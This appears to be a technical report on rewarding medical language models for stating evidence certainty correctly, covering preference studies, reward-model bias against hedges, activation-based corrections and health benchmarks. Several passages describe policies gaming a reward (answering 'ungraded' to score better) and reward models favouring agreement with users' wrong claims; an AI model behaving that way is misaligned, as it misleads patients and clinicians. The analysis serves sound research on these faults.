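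The reward also needs a date for each grade, because new evidence can change the grade. In the 1990s, observational studies suggested that hormone replacement therapy substantially reduced women's cardiovascular risk after menopause. Equally weak evidence suggested that it raised the risk of breast cancer. According to Andrews and colleagues, randomised trials later refuted the cardiovascular benefit, at least in women well past menopause, while the cancer risk proved real. "Low certainty" was the right grade for both claims at the time, and an answer that said so would have served women better than the firm advice many of them received. A reward that still used those grades today would penalise a policy for giving answers that reflect the trial results.

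Databases can make this mistake easy. BIGG-REC, an online collection of guideline recommendations, has an entry marked "Retired" that still lists two recommendations as strong with high certainty. A program that collected only the grade and strength would treat them as current. Developers would need to store the status and date as well, and recheck the references before each training run. Even then, a policy that has memorised a grade will keep repeating it after a panel changes it. One partial remedy is to include the current evidence summary in the question during training and reward the policy for reporting the grade given there.

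Many questions have no evidence grade. A panel may never have asked the question, or may have asked and found no studies, as happened with 21 of the 202 recommendations that Chong and colleagues analysed. The benzodiazepine guideline puts "Clinical Consensus" in place of a certainty rating where its recommendations rest on expert agreement. Some advice has no grade because it's too obvious for anyone to study. Treating all of these as "very low" would be a mistake, because panels give that grade only after appraising the evidence.

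The safest default is to leave the certainty criterion out of the score when no reference exists. In the invented steroid rubric, an answer that met all the other criteria would then score 2.2 / 2.2, or 1, whatever grade it gave. The drawback is that the policy could make up a grade without penalty.

A stricter version would reward the policy for stating that no guideline body has graded the question, when that is true, and give it nothing for naming a grade. This discourages inventing grades but lets the policy avoid naming a real one by answering "ungraded". Suppose a correct "ungraded" earns 1, and the policy expects its best guess at a grade to earn 0.767 if a grade exists, as in the illustration. It will then score better by answering "ungraded" whenever it puts the chance that no grade exists above 43%. Developers can move this threshold by changing the credit, but they need a reliable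 register of what panels have graded, or the reward will penalize the policy for naming real grades as if it had invented them.

They could also fill the gaps with grades produced by a model. *Efficiency must not compromise trustworthiness in rating certainty and formulating recommendations* (Wu, Guyatt and Yao, 2025) proposes the Core GRADE principles as a basis for AI-assisted ratings. Model-produced grades would let the reward cover far more questions, but training would reinforce any errors in them. It would make sense to label these grades as provisional, give them less weight than a panel's, and have a human reviewer check a sample before training begins.

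## What clinicians and patients prefer when they compare answers

A preference-trained reward model can favour correctly graded answers only if voters do, so it matters what people choose when they compare health answers.

In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, an influential early study, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions from a medical forum on Reddit, each with a doctor's reply, and had ChatGPT answer them too. Three health professionals judged each pair without being told who wrote which reply. They preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations.

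The chatbot's replies averaged 211 words and the doctors' averaged 52. The chatbot's share of preferences fell to 62.0% against the longest quarter of the doctors' replies, so length, or what the extra words contained, probably explains part of its lead. The evaluators were also coauthors of the paper, and they did not rate accuracy separately.

The published examples show how much information a vote leaves out. For a question about a head injury, all three evaluators preferred the chatbot's answer. On average, they rated the doctor's information slightly higher (4.67 against 4.33 out of 5) but the chatbot's empathy much higher (4.67 against 2.33). For a question about a lingering cough, two of the three preferred the doctor's answer, even though the chatbot's had higher average ratings for both quality and empathy. A reward model fitted to these votes would be trained only on which answer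 won, not on the ratings.

Longer answers don't always score higher. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of real questions about medicines, physicians outperformed ChatGPT, though their median reply was 77 words and ChatGPT's was 186. However, the evaluators recognised almost every chatbot reply as AI-written, which may have influenced their scores.

### Votes and ratings from the same clinicians

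To learn which qualities a preference vote reflects, researchers need voters who also rate the answers on separate criteria. Clinicians do both on MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation), a platform for testing medical language models. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 blinded comparisons by more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries, covering answers from 13 models. The clinicians rated answers from −2 (a severe failure) to +2 (strong performance), with −1 meaning a notable problem, such as an omission that could mislead.

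The researchers compared votes with ratings using two measures, calculated on the 5,168 comparisons with complete data. The contradiction rate is the share of votes in which the clinician rated the chosen answer lower than the rejected one on a given criterion. The non-informativeness rate also counts votes in which the clinician rated the two answers equally.

| Criterion | Contradiction rate | Non-informativeness rate | Ties | Chosen answer rated higher |
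|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and guideline alignment | 2.1% | 39.0% | 36.9% | 61.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 41.5% | 39.1% | 58.5% |
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 46.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% |
| Uncertainty management | 4.0% | 45.3% | 41.3% | 54.7% |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety. They emphasise the non-informativeness rates and add that in 19.8% of votes the chosen answer had no advantage on any criterion.

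The same numbers support a milder reading, because nearly all the non-informative votes are ties, and a tie can mean that both answers were good. A clinician who gives both answers +2 for accuracy has to choose on some other basis, and clarity is a reasonable one. When clinicians rated the two answers differently for accuracy, they chose the more accurate one 97% of the time, and the equivalent figure for uncertainty management was 93%.

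These percentages may overstate how well the votes track quality on each criterion, because the same person voted and rated, and someone who has just picked an answer may rate it higher on every criterion. Ratings from a second clinician who hadn't seen the vote would be a stricter test. That test would be noisy for uncertainty management, because it was one of the criteria on which the platform's raters agreed least.

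A high figure for uncertainty management also doesn't mean that clinicians chose answers for that quality. Elhassan and colleagues found that answers that failed on accuracy or harmlessness tended to score worse on the other criteria too, including uncertainty management. A clinician who chose answers only for their accuracy would therefore still seem to reward good handling of uncertainty. Separating the two would require comparing equally accurate answers that express uncertainty differently, and the published analysis doesn't isolate such pairs.

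### How much of a vote is surface?

Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict the votes from different groups of features. They measured the fit with a pseudo-R², which is 0 when the features don't help predict votes and approaches 1 as the predictions become perfect. Safety features (accuracy and harmlessness ratings) reached 0.551, and "surface" features (length, clarity and completeness) reached 0.588. Behaviour features (refusals and advice to seek care) reached only 0.0002, but such behaviour was rare in the answers. Rescaled to total 100%, the shares are 48.3% for safety, 51.6% for surface features and 0.1% for behaviour.

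The researchers interpret this as surface features slightly outweighing safety. But clinicians rated clarity and completeness, and completeness is hardly superficial in medicine. An answer that recommends a drug without mentioning a dangerous side effect is incomplete. So is one that reports a benefit without mentioning that the evidence is weak, and a clinician might lower its completeness rating for that omission. The safety group did not include the uncertainty ratings.

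The split also doesn't show how much the surface features and safety ratings overlap. Their separate scores add up to 1.139, but a model with all the features reaches only 0.731. Adding the surface features to the safety ratings improves the fit by about 0.18, and adding the safety ratings to the surface features improves it by about 0.14. Most of what either group explains is also explained by the other, so these data don't show which group clinicians were responding to. The surface features' share also varies by specialty: it is 66.4% in urology and 54.1% in internal medicine.

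In the paper, the model clinicians preferred most, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, while the second most preferred, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed in 7.2%. This gap is hard to interpret because the models answered different sets of cases. A failure rate depends partly on how hard the cases were, whereas a vote compares two answers to the same case. For instance, models that read electrocardiogram images faced a task on which 89.9% of answers failed on accuracy or harmlessness. The contradiction and non-informativeness rates avoid this problem because they are based on comparisons between answers to the same case.

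Elhassan and colleagues reversed every vote in which the clinician had rated the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then recalculated the ranking. Developers could clean preference data in the same way before training a reward model, but by the rates in the table, this would change at most about 6% of the fully rated votes. It would not change ties or correct votes for answers that handled uncertainty worse.

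### The reasons clinicians give

*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where clinicians ask their own questions, compare answers from two randomly chosen models and can explain their choice. By November 2025, the platform had collected 1,571 preferences, 153 of them with a written reason.

About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. Only about 10% mentioned references or up-to-date guidelines, although roughly a third of the questions were about treatment and guidelines. In these comments, one clinician noticed a reference that didn't exist, and another cited a 2024 guideline update with a new threshold for starting bicarbonate.

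A language model sorted the reasons into five categories, none of which was about uncertainty or the strength of evidence. A clinician's praise for an answer that admitted the trials were poor would have gone under accuracy, references or "miscellaneous". The 10% is therefore not an estimate of how many clinicians care about evidence strength. People who write a reason may also differ from the other 90%.

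Wu and colleagues also tested the effect of style. Preferred answers were longer (a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804), but length had no clear effect once the analysis accounted for formatting and for which model wrote the answer. Bold text made an answer more likely to be preferred, and lists made it less likely. Citations had no clear effect, though the analysis recorded only whether an answer contained any, so an invented reference counted the same as a real one.

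Neither MOOVE nor MedArena asked clinicians to check an answer against an evidence grade. On MOOVE, "accuracy" included alignment with guidelines, but a clinician can judge that an answer gives the guideline's advice without knowing how the panel graded the evidence behind it. In the earlier steroid question, one answer says that steroids reduce deaths in severe pneumonia, and another says that they may. A clinician who remembers that the pooled trials showed a benefit could reasonably give both answers +2 for accuracy and then vote for the one that reads better. If the panel rated the evidence low, only the second answer uses GRADE's wording, but this clinician would still vote for the first if it were better written.

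The median MedArena user also spent only 55 seconds on a pair of answers, which is long enough to spot a wrong dose but not to look up a guideline's evidence table.

Rating uncertainty separately reveals differences that a single vote would hide. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* gave assessors separate items for "Recognizes Uncertainty" and "Referencing" when they judged answers to health questions from Reddit. Gemini 2.5 Pro received more than 90% agreement on every item except referencing. GPT-5 fell short of that level on referencing, empathy and recognising uncertainty. An answer can recognise uncertainty but attach it to the wrong claim or overstate it.

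### Lay readers

Patients know less than clinicians about the trials behind an answer, so they have to rely more on how it reads. *What is AI "Empathy"?* repeated the Reddit comparison with online participants, who also rated chatbot replies above doctors' replies for quality and empathy, as well as for liking and trust. The chatbot used more validation, more structure and less directive language than the doctors did. Participants gave the highest empathy ratings to chatbot replies they believed a physician had written.

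People can trust even poor answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early language model, answer 150 questions from an online medical service. Four physicians judged the accuracy of each answer. In one experiment, 96 lay participants each rated ten replies without knowing their source.

| Source of reply | Participants who called it valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) |
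|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 |

The low-accuracy answers did about as well as the doctors' replies, with no statistically significant differences between the two. But an answer counted as "low accuracy" even if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes", so some of these answers were doubtful rather than wrong. Participants were also imagining themselves as the patient, and the replies averaged fewer than 50 words, far shorter than a typical chatbot answer today.

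One published pair of answers shows how a hedge can hide a mistake. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explaining that the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed", which a lay reader could easily mistake for a careful summary of uncertain evidence.

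Readers judge accuracy better when the error is obvious. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers about common symptoms. Inaccurate answers scored about 2 points lower for trust on a 7-point scale. In one, the chatbot advised a user with heartburn to "just ignore it" and claimed that heartburn is never dangerous; 76.5% of participants disagreed that this was accurate. Only 41.7% disagreed that an answer was accurate when it attributed a headache with visual disturbance to probable eye strain or dehydration. Calling low-certainty evidence "moderate" is a much subtler error than either.

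Prior beliefs matter too. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) compared advice attributed to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT. According to PsyPost's news report on the experiment, *People trust human nurses more than AI*, the intuitiveness of the advice mattered most among the 1,502 US participants. If voters behave the same way, a well-supported but surprising answer could lose to a weakly supported one that matches what they already think.

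### Does wording uncertainty cost trust?

A few experiments vary how an answer expresses uncertainty. Denecke and Gabarron wrote some of their answers confidently and others tentatively. Across the ten accurate answers, participants' average rating of how confident the chatbot sounded was 5.4 out of 7 for the confident answers and 5.3 for the tentative ones. Their average willingness to follow the advice was 5.1 and 5.2, respectively. This suggests that readers barely noticed the difference in tone, but an AI tool generated the wording and the researchers didn't check that the two tones differed. They also didn't vary tone independently of accuracy and disclaimers.

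More explicit doubt has a clearer effect. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system prefaced its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants trusted it less, agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. Raters who voted according to their confidence in the system would have penalised the wording that most improved accuracy.

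*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites earlier work in which first-person doubt reduced reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." did. GRADE's wording is also impersonal, so an answer that uses it may lose fewer votes than one that uses "I'm not sure", but readers may also be more likely to overlook the wording.

In one experiment, 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with a model's help. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each reasoning step, and some saw a colour for each word. Colouring the words made people agree with the model more. The other two formats made people less confident in their own answers, and scores for each step also led them to check outside sources less. No format reliably improved accuracy.

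General warnings have a similar limit. In an experiment with 500 people, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, 2026) found that structured warnings about AI's risks lowered trust in its health information but didn't make people more confident about when to rely on it.

Showing uncertainty can also raise trust. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, pharmacists trusted a pill-recognition tool more by the end of the session when it displayed its uncertainty. The study was small, and average trust over the whole session did not differ significantly. Pharmacists can check a pill themselves, which makes an uncertainty display more useful to them than to a patient reading about a drug trial.

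All these experiments concern doubt about the AI or its answer. The closest test of an evidence grade, which predates modern chatbots, is *The effects of quality of evidence communication* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021). It reports two randomised trials in which 2,140 US participants read an infographic about eye protection and COVID-19. Those told that the quality of the evidence was low trusted the information less than those told nothing about quality (by 0.25 standard deviations) and considered eye protection less effective (by 0.19 standard deviations).

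A grade is meant to lower trust in weak evidence. The lower rating for effectiveness is more awkward, since low certainty doesn't mean a small effect. Guideline developers recognise this problem, and in *Co-design workshops to develop evidence synthesis summary formats*, one participant warned that readers may take very low certainty to mean that a treatment doesn't work. A voter who made this mistake might reject a correctly graded answer for being too pessimistic about the treatment.

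Even a small loss of trust could matter to a reward model. If trust ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.25 standard deviations means that a random reader who didn't see the label would report more trust than a random reader who did about 57% of the time. In the earlier illustration with invented numbers, a 57% preference for the more confident answer was about enough to overturn the evidence grade. The comparison is rough because Schneider's participants each rated one infographic rather than choosing between two.

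Büchter, Betsch and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*, wrote eight versions of a research summary about a fictitious tinnitus drug, varying the degree, source and size of the uncertainty. Researchers could reuse these summaries in an experiment on choice, showing voters two versions at a time and telling half the voters how a panel had graded the evidence. If only the informed half chose the version that matched the grade, developers would know they need to give voters the grade before collecting votes.

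## Tests of whether reward models penalise stated uncertainty

Two answers in a preference vote usually differ in many ways, which makes it hard to tell how much their confident tone affected the vote. A reward model can score any text, so researchers can write two versions of an answer that differ only in how confident they sound and compare the scores.

### Early tests

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. They paired questions about capital cities with 30 common ways of opening a reply. The average score was 4.03 for plain openings ("It's..."), 0.82 for emphatic ones ("I'm 100% certain it's...") and −1.86 for hedged ones ("I'm not sure, maybe it's..."). Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings implies that raters would choose the plain one more than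 99% of the time.

The replies stopped after the opening, before naming a city. This isolates the effect of the wording, but a reply that breaks off at "maybe it's" is unusual input for a reward model, and complete answers might show a different gap in scores.

Zhou and colleagues also examined four preference datasets used to train this reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Annotators chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than emphatic text. They also preferred plain text to emphatic text by 9%, so their bias was against hedges rather than towards certainty.

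The annotators' preference was mild. A 9% difference corresponds to a gap of less than half a point under the Bradley–Terry formula, far below 5.89. The unfinished replies may explain part of the discrepancy, but the reward model may also have amplified a weak pattern in its training data. That pattern may not reflect a dislike of hedging, because people may hedge more when their answers are worse.

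### Confidence ratings attached to answers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, scored complete answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models that pairs a better and a worse answer to each question. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer, with a prompt explaining that the scale ran from 0 to 10. The ratings were random, so they did not reflect the answers' quality.

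The reward models consistently scored the same answer higher when it came with a confidence rating of 7 to 10 than when it came with a rating of 0 to 3. This happened with both the better and the worse answers. Giving the worse answer a high rating and the better answer a low one made the reward models choose the worse answer much more often.

Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. The first retrains the reward model on four copies of each pair, so that it scores a better answer higher when the rating is high and a worse answer higher when the rating is low. The second leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the rating, scores the answer alone, and then adjusts the score:

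r = r̂ + 2 × (r̂ − r̄) × (s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the score without the rating, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. With a running average of 1.0, an answer that scores 1.5 ends up with 1.9 if it states 90% confidence and 1.1 if it states 10%. An answer that scores 0.5 ends up with 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.9 at 10%. High confidence therefore raises the final score only when r̂ is above the running average.

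The researchers compared the confidence that trained models stated with how often they were right. For a version of Llama 3 answering commonsense questions directly, the average gap was 17 percentage points after ordinary training, 12 with the first remedy and 5 with the second. Accuracy stayed between 76% and 77%. The second remedy helped less on professional exam questions, where the gap fell from 41 points to 33 and accuracy fell from 50% to 48%.

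Both remedies tie confidence to the quality of the answer, which would be a mistake for evidence grades. If a developer replaced "Confidence: 9" with "Certainty of evidence: high" and applied the first remedy, the reward model would learn to prefer "high" on every good answer, including those about treatments that only one poor trial supports.

### Five reward models and one hedge

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test. It covered three recent reward models from the Skywork family, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used. The questions came from four collections covering mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. Each answer appeared in a direct form, "The answer is...", and a hedged form, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...".

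They argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank the four possible answers like this:

r(right) ≥ r(right, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

A hedge should cost a right answer a little at most, and it should help a wrong one, because it warns the reader.

All five reward models tended to score wrong answers higher when they were direct than when they were hedged. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and question set was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with plausible wrong options, where it scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time.

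Fein and colleagues also measured how often each reward model scored the right answer above an unhedged wrong one. Adding the hedge to the right answer lowered this accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The first two result columns below are for MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and the last is an average over all four collections. Each cell gives the figure before and after the researchers' correction.

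| Reward model | Wrong answer scores higher when hedged | Hedged right answer beats direct wrong answer | Accuracy lost by hedging (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2.4% → 47.1% | 46.3% → 73.0% | 27.1 → 0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6.1% → 69.7% | 55.6% → 79.9% | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2.9% → 82.9% | 30.9% → 78.2% | 30.6 → −1.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28.3% → 80.4% | 56.8% → 81.3% | 22.6 → 0.5 |
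| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 37.6% → 48.9% | 46.0% → 50.5% | 9.4 → −3.6 |

Before the correction, three of the five models scored the hedged right answer below the direct wrong one more than half the time. The OpenAssistant model lost the least accuracy, but it had little to lose because it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

The reward model Skywork-Llama preferred direct answers to hedged ones almost equally often whether or not it could answer the question. It scored the direct version of the right answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time on MMLU questions it ranked correctly, and 98.6% of the time on those it ranked incorrectly.

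### Removing the hedge from the score

A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, called activations, and then computes the answer's score from them. If hedging shifts the activations in a consistent direction, researchers can find that direction and remove it without retraining the model.

Fein and colleagues first took pairs with the same question and answer, one hedged and one direct, and recorded the final activations for each. They averaged the activations of the hedged answers, subtracted the average for the direct ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This difference of means, p, is the hedging direction. For any new answer with activations h, they measured how far h extends along p and subtracted that part:

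h′ = h − α(p · h)p

The reward model then computes its score from h′. Setting α to 1 removes the whole component, and a smaller value removes part of it.

In an invented example, a reward model has only two activations. The first tracks correctness, the second tracks hedging, and the score is twice the first minus three times the second. A direct right answer has activations (2, 0) and scores 4, a direct wrong answer has (1, 0) and scores 2, and a hedged right answer has (2, 1) and scores 1, which is lower than the wrong answer. Setting the second activation to zero raises the hedged answer's score to 4, so both right answers then score higher than the wrong one.

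The real correction removed nearly all of the accuracy loss, as the table shows, and left average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broader test of reward models, at 70.1%. Skywork-Llama was still somewhat sensitive to correctness after the correction. It preferred the direct version of a right answer on 65.4% of the MMLU questions it ranked correctly and 33.7% of those it ranked incorrectly.

The method was less reliable for explicit labels. Fein and colleagues attached "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured the correlation between each reward model's highest-scoring label and the answer's correctness. Fully removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama. Removing half left Skywork-Llama's correlation unchanged at 0.35. These labels look more like GRADE's levels than the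 hedge does, so anyone correcting a reward model's response to grade labels would have to tune the strength of the removal for each model or risk deleting useful information along with the bias.

Other biases were harder to remove with this method. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models scored agreement higher in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions they otherwise ranked correctly. Removing the direction for agreement often also reduced agreement with users who were right. A weak preference for the writing styles of particular language models was similarly hard to isolate. Even after a developer removed the penalty for hedging, a reward model could therefore still reward an answer for agreeing with a patient who writes "I've read that this supplement works".

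Even where it works, the correction only makes a reward model roughly neutral about hedges, without teaching it which treatments need them. The correction would be useful in a combined reward, where it could stop a preference score from overriding a separate criterion for the evidence grade.

### Length penalties and overconfidence

Stating the strength of the evidence takes extra words, so it also matters how length affects a reward model's scores. A common complaint is that reward models favour long answers. Fein and colleagues tested this with school mathematics problems, comparing a wrong answer with a concise right answer (171 words on average) and a padded version of the right answer (477 words).

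| Reward model | Concise right answer beats wrong one | Padded right answer beats wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The older model has the well-known bias towards long answers, while the four newer ones penalise padding. Their developers curated the training data to discourage that bias and seem to have overcorrected. On RewardBench 2, however, the newer models' scores still rose with length, perhaps because longer answers there are often better.

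Penalising length can also affect a model's stated confidence. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against the Skywork-Llama reward model and subtracted up to 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens (word fragments). With the largest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Hedges make answers longer, so a length penalty favours leaving them out.

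In the runs without a length penalty, the policy's stated confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, even though this reward model's accuracy had dropped by 27 points on hedged answers. A bias that appears in a test of fixed answers therefore may not carry over to the policy. One possible reason is that the policy seldom hedged, which would have left GRPO little to penalise. However, Leng and colleagues found that models stated higher confidence after preference training, so the effect probably depends on the models and the training set-up.

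Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish removing a bias from shifting it to another feature. They recommend using the corrected reward to train a model or select answers, then measuring the length, confidence and agreement with users of the resulting answers. A developer who removed the hedging penalty from a medical reward model would need to do the same.

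Developers sometimes penalise hedges on purpose. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to caption images, discourages captions that hedge everything to avoid being caught in an error. It counts words such as "probably" and "may", allows a number that depends on the caption's length, and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each one above that number. Five extra hedges cut the reward by almost 40%. The rule makes sense for captions, but GRADE uses these same words for moderate and low certainty, so an accurate summary of a treatment with many poorly studied outcomes could lose much of its reward.

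### Judges can penalise hedges too

The judge that scores answers against a rubric may have a similar bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave five language models a question, a reference answer and an answer to mark as correct or incorrect. The researchers added confident or hedged phrases without changing the facts.

The smallest open model, Llama-3-8B, accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers in plain form, 90.1% with confident phrases added and 47.8% with hedges added. The larger Llama-3-70B's acceptance rate fell only from 94.8% to 91.8% with hedges. In a separate comparison, adding hedges to a stronger model's answers switched more than 30% of the judges' preferences to a weaker model's answers.

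Human judges in the same research based their verdicts on correctness and did not mark hedges down, whereas Zhou's annotators, who chose between whole texts, did. The narrower question about correctness may have helped, which would favour asking voters directly whether an answer matches the evidence grade. Developers should also test a language-model judge on hedged and unhedged versions of an answer before using it. The language models used as judges in this experiment are old, and current ones may handle hedges better.

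### From the speaker's doubt to the state of the evidence

All these tests vary how sure the speaker sounds, not how certain the speaker says the evidence is. A reward model could penalise "I'm not entirely sure" but not "the evidence is very uncertain", or it could penalise both.

The ideal ranking would also have to change. Fein and colleagues rank a direct correct answer above a hedged one, which is reasonable when a question has a known answer. But if a panel has rated the evidence on steroids as low certainty, "steroids may reduce deaths" should score above "steroids reduce deaths". A reward model that ranked the direct claim higher would follow their ordering but favour a claim that overstates the evidence.

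A search of preprints found no test of this kind on medical text. MMLU includes medical subjects, but Fein and colleagues don't report results for them separately. Related medical papers test for other faults. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measures whether judges favour medical answers from their own model, and *MedPRMBench* (2026) measures whether reward models mark correct reasoning steps as wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, warns that judges often confuse surface features with substance. This makes a similar bias plausible in medicine but doesn't establish it.

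A medical version would take few resources to run. Researchers could take questions with published grades and write each answer in GRADE's wording for all four levels, keeping the treatment, outcome and size of effect the same. They could then check whether the highest-scoring version changes with the published grade. If the high-certainty wording, such as "steroids reduce deaths", scored highest at every grade, the reward model would be favouring confidence. Including the panel's evidence summary in half the questions would show whether the reward model lacks the grade or fails to use it.

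The test should also include a hedge that gives no information about the evidence, such as "please consult a doctor". *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives this phrase 2 points out of 5 when the answer doesn't address the specific uncertainty. It gives 3 points for naming the source of the doubt, such as a missing chest X-ray, and 5 for clearly separating what is established, probable, possible and unresolved. "Steroids reduce deaths, but please consult a doctor" sounds cautious but overstates low-certainty evidence. If a reward model scored it above "steroids may reduce deaths", removing the penalty for hedges would not be enough to make the reward match the evidence grade.

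## Clinical evaluations of how model answers handle weak evidence

Developers test medical models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring method. Several recent benchmarks include questions on which the evidence is weak, and their results show how answers change as evidence weakens. Developers can also reuse a benchmark's scoring criteria as a training reward.

### HealthBench

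The best-known benchmark of this kind is HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues published for OpenAI in 2025. LLMReference's *HealthBench*, a leaderboard page, describes it as 5,000 realistic health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), a judge model checks each answer against its rubric, and the score is the share of available points earned.

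One HealthBench theme, labelled "Hedging", covers responding under uncertainty. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, an evaluation of an assistant called DR. INFO, reproduces a conversation from this theme. A user demands a final answer on the cause of a headache and refuses to give more information. DR. INFO declines to diagnose, lists possible causes from dehydration to infection, and recommends seeing a professional.

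That reply is sensible, but its uncertainty comes from missing facts about the patient. Even if excellent trials supported every headache treatment, the assistant still couldn't name the cause. A criterion that gives points for declining to guess checks whether the answer hedges, without using an evidence grade.

A physician writing criteria for another conversation could require the answer to call the evidence low certainty, but HealthBench's design doesn't make this mandatory. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) object in *GAPS* that HealthBench has no formal link between its rubrics and the hierarchy of medical evidence. They were promoting a rival benchmark, but the objection is fair, because a point for a "correct" statement may reflect a guideline or only what one physician considered important.

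*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examined why physicians disagreed when grading the benchmark's answers. Differences between individual physicians were small, and about 82% of the variation was specific to the case. Missing information that someone could have supplied multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. Genuine medical ambiguity had no effect (odds ratio 1.01).

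Weak evidence is one source of genuine ambiguity, so this might suggest that physicians' verdicts are just as reliable when the evidence is weak, but that depends on what they had to decide. Two physicians can easily agree that an answer admits uncertainty, but they would have more to disagree about if they had to decide whether "low" was the right grade for the evidence.

Overall HealthBench scores don't isolate how well a model handles weak evidence. In older results that OpenAI published alongside its gpt-oss models, GPT-4o scored 32.0% on HealthBench and o3 scored 59.8%. On HealthBench Hard, a set of challenging conversations, they scored 0.0% and 31.6%. On HealthBench Consensus, which uses criteria validated by at least two physicians, all seven models in those results scored between 82.6% and 92.8%.

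LLMReference lists a length-adjusted score of 57.0 from June 2026 for the GPT-5.6 preview. Its raw score was 55.6, with answers averaging 1,764 characters. The raw score is lower than o3's, but longer answers tend to meet more criteria, so raw scores can favour a wordier model. None of these overall scores shows how a model did on questions with weak evidence.

HealthBench Professional (Hicks et al., 2026) uses real chats with clinicians, who may be more likely than patients to ask how good the trials are. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* says that progress in health includes "explaining uncertainty without overstating confidence". It says the two benchmarks assess accuracy, safety, communication, context awareness, completeness and appropriate escalation. An answer's account of the evidence could count under accuracy or completeness, but it has no category of its own.

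### Lung cancer questions that the guideline doesn't settle

Chen and colleagues designed GAPS to tie every criterion to published evidence. They started with the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN) guideline on non-small cell lung cancer and followed its citations for three rounds, adding the cited papers each time. Software then generated 92 questions and 1,691 criteria from this collection.

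An agent (a language model that plans its own searches) wrote the criteria by imitating a GRADE review. It turned each question into one or more PICO questions and searched for guidelines first, then systematic reviews, randomised trials and observational studies. If it found too little, it broadened the search, for example to a related population. It then summarised the evidence and noted its certainty. Finally, it extracted positive criteria for content that an answer must, should or could usefully include, and negative criteria for errors ranging from harmless slips to dangerous advice.

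Chen and colleagues' method only partly imitates GRADE. They call the search order the "GRADE evidence ladder", though GRADE is not a ladder. Their description of the appraisal mentions risk of bias, consistency and directness but not imprecision or publication bias. The agent also sorts the positive criteria by clinical importance, so a note that the evidence is of low certainty might become a criterion or be dropped at that step.

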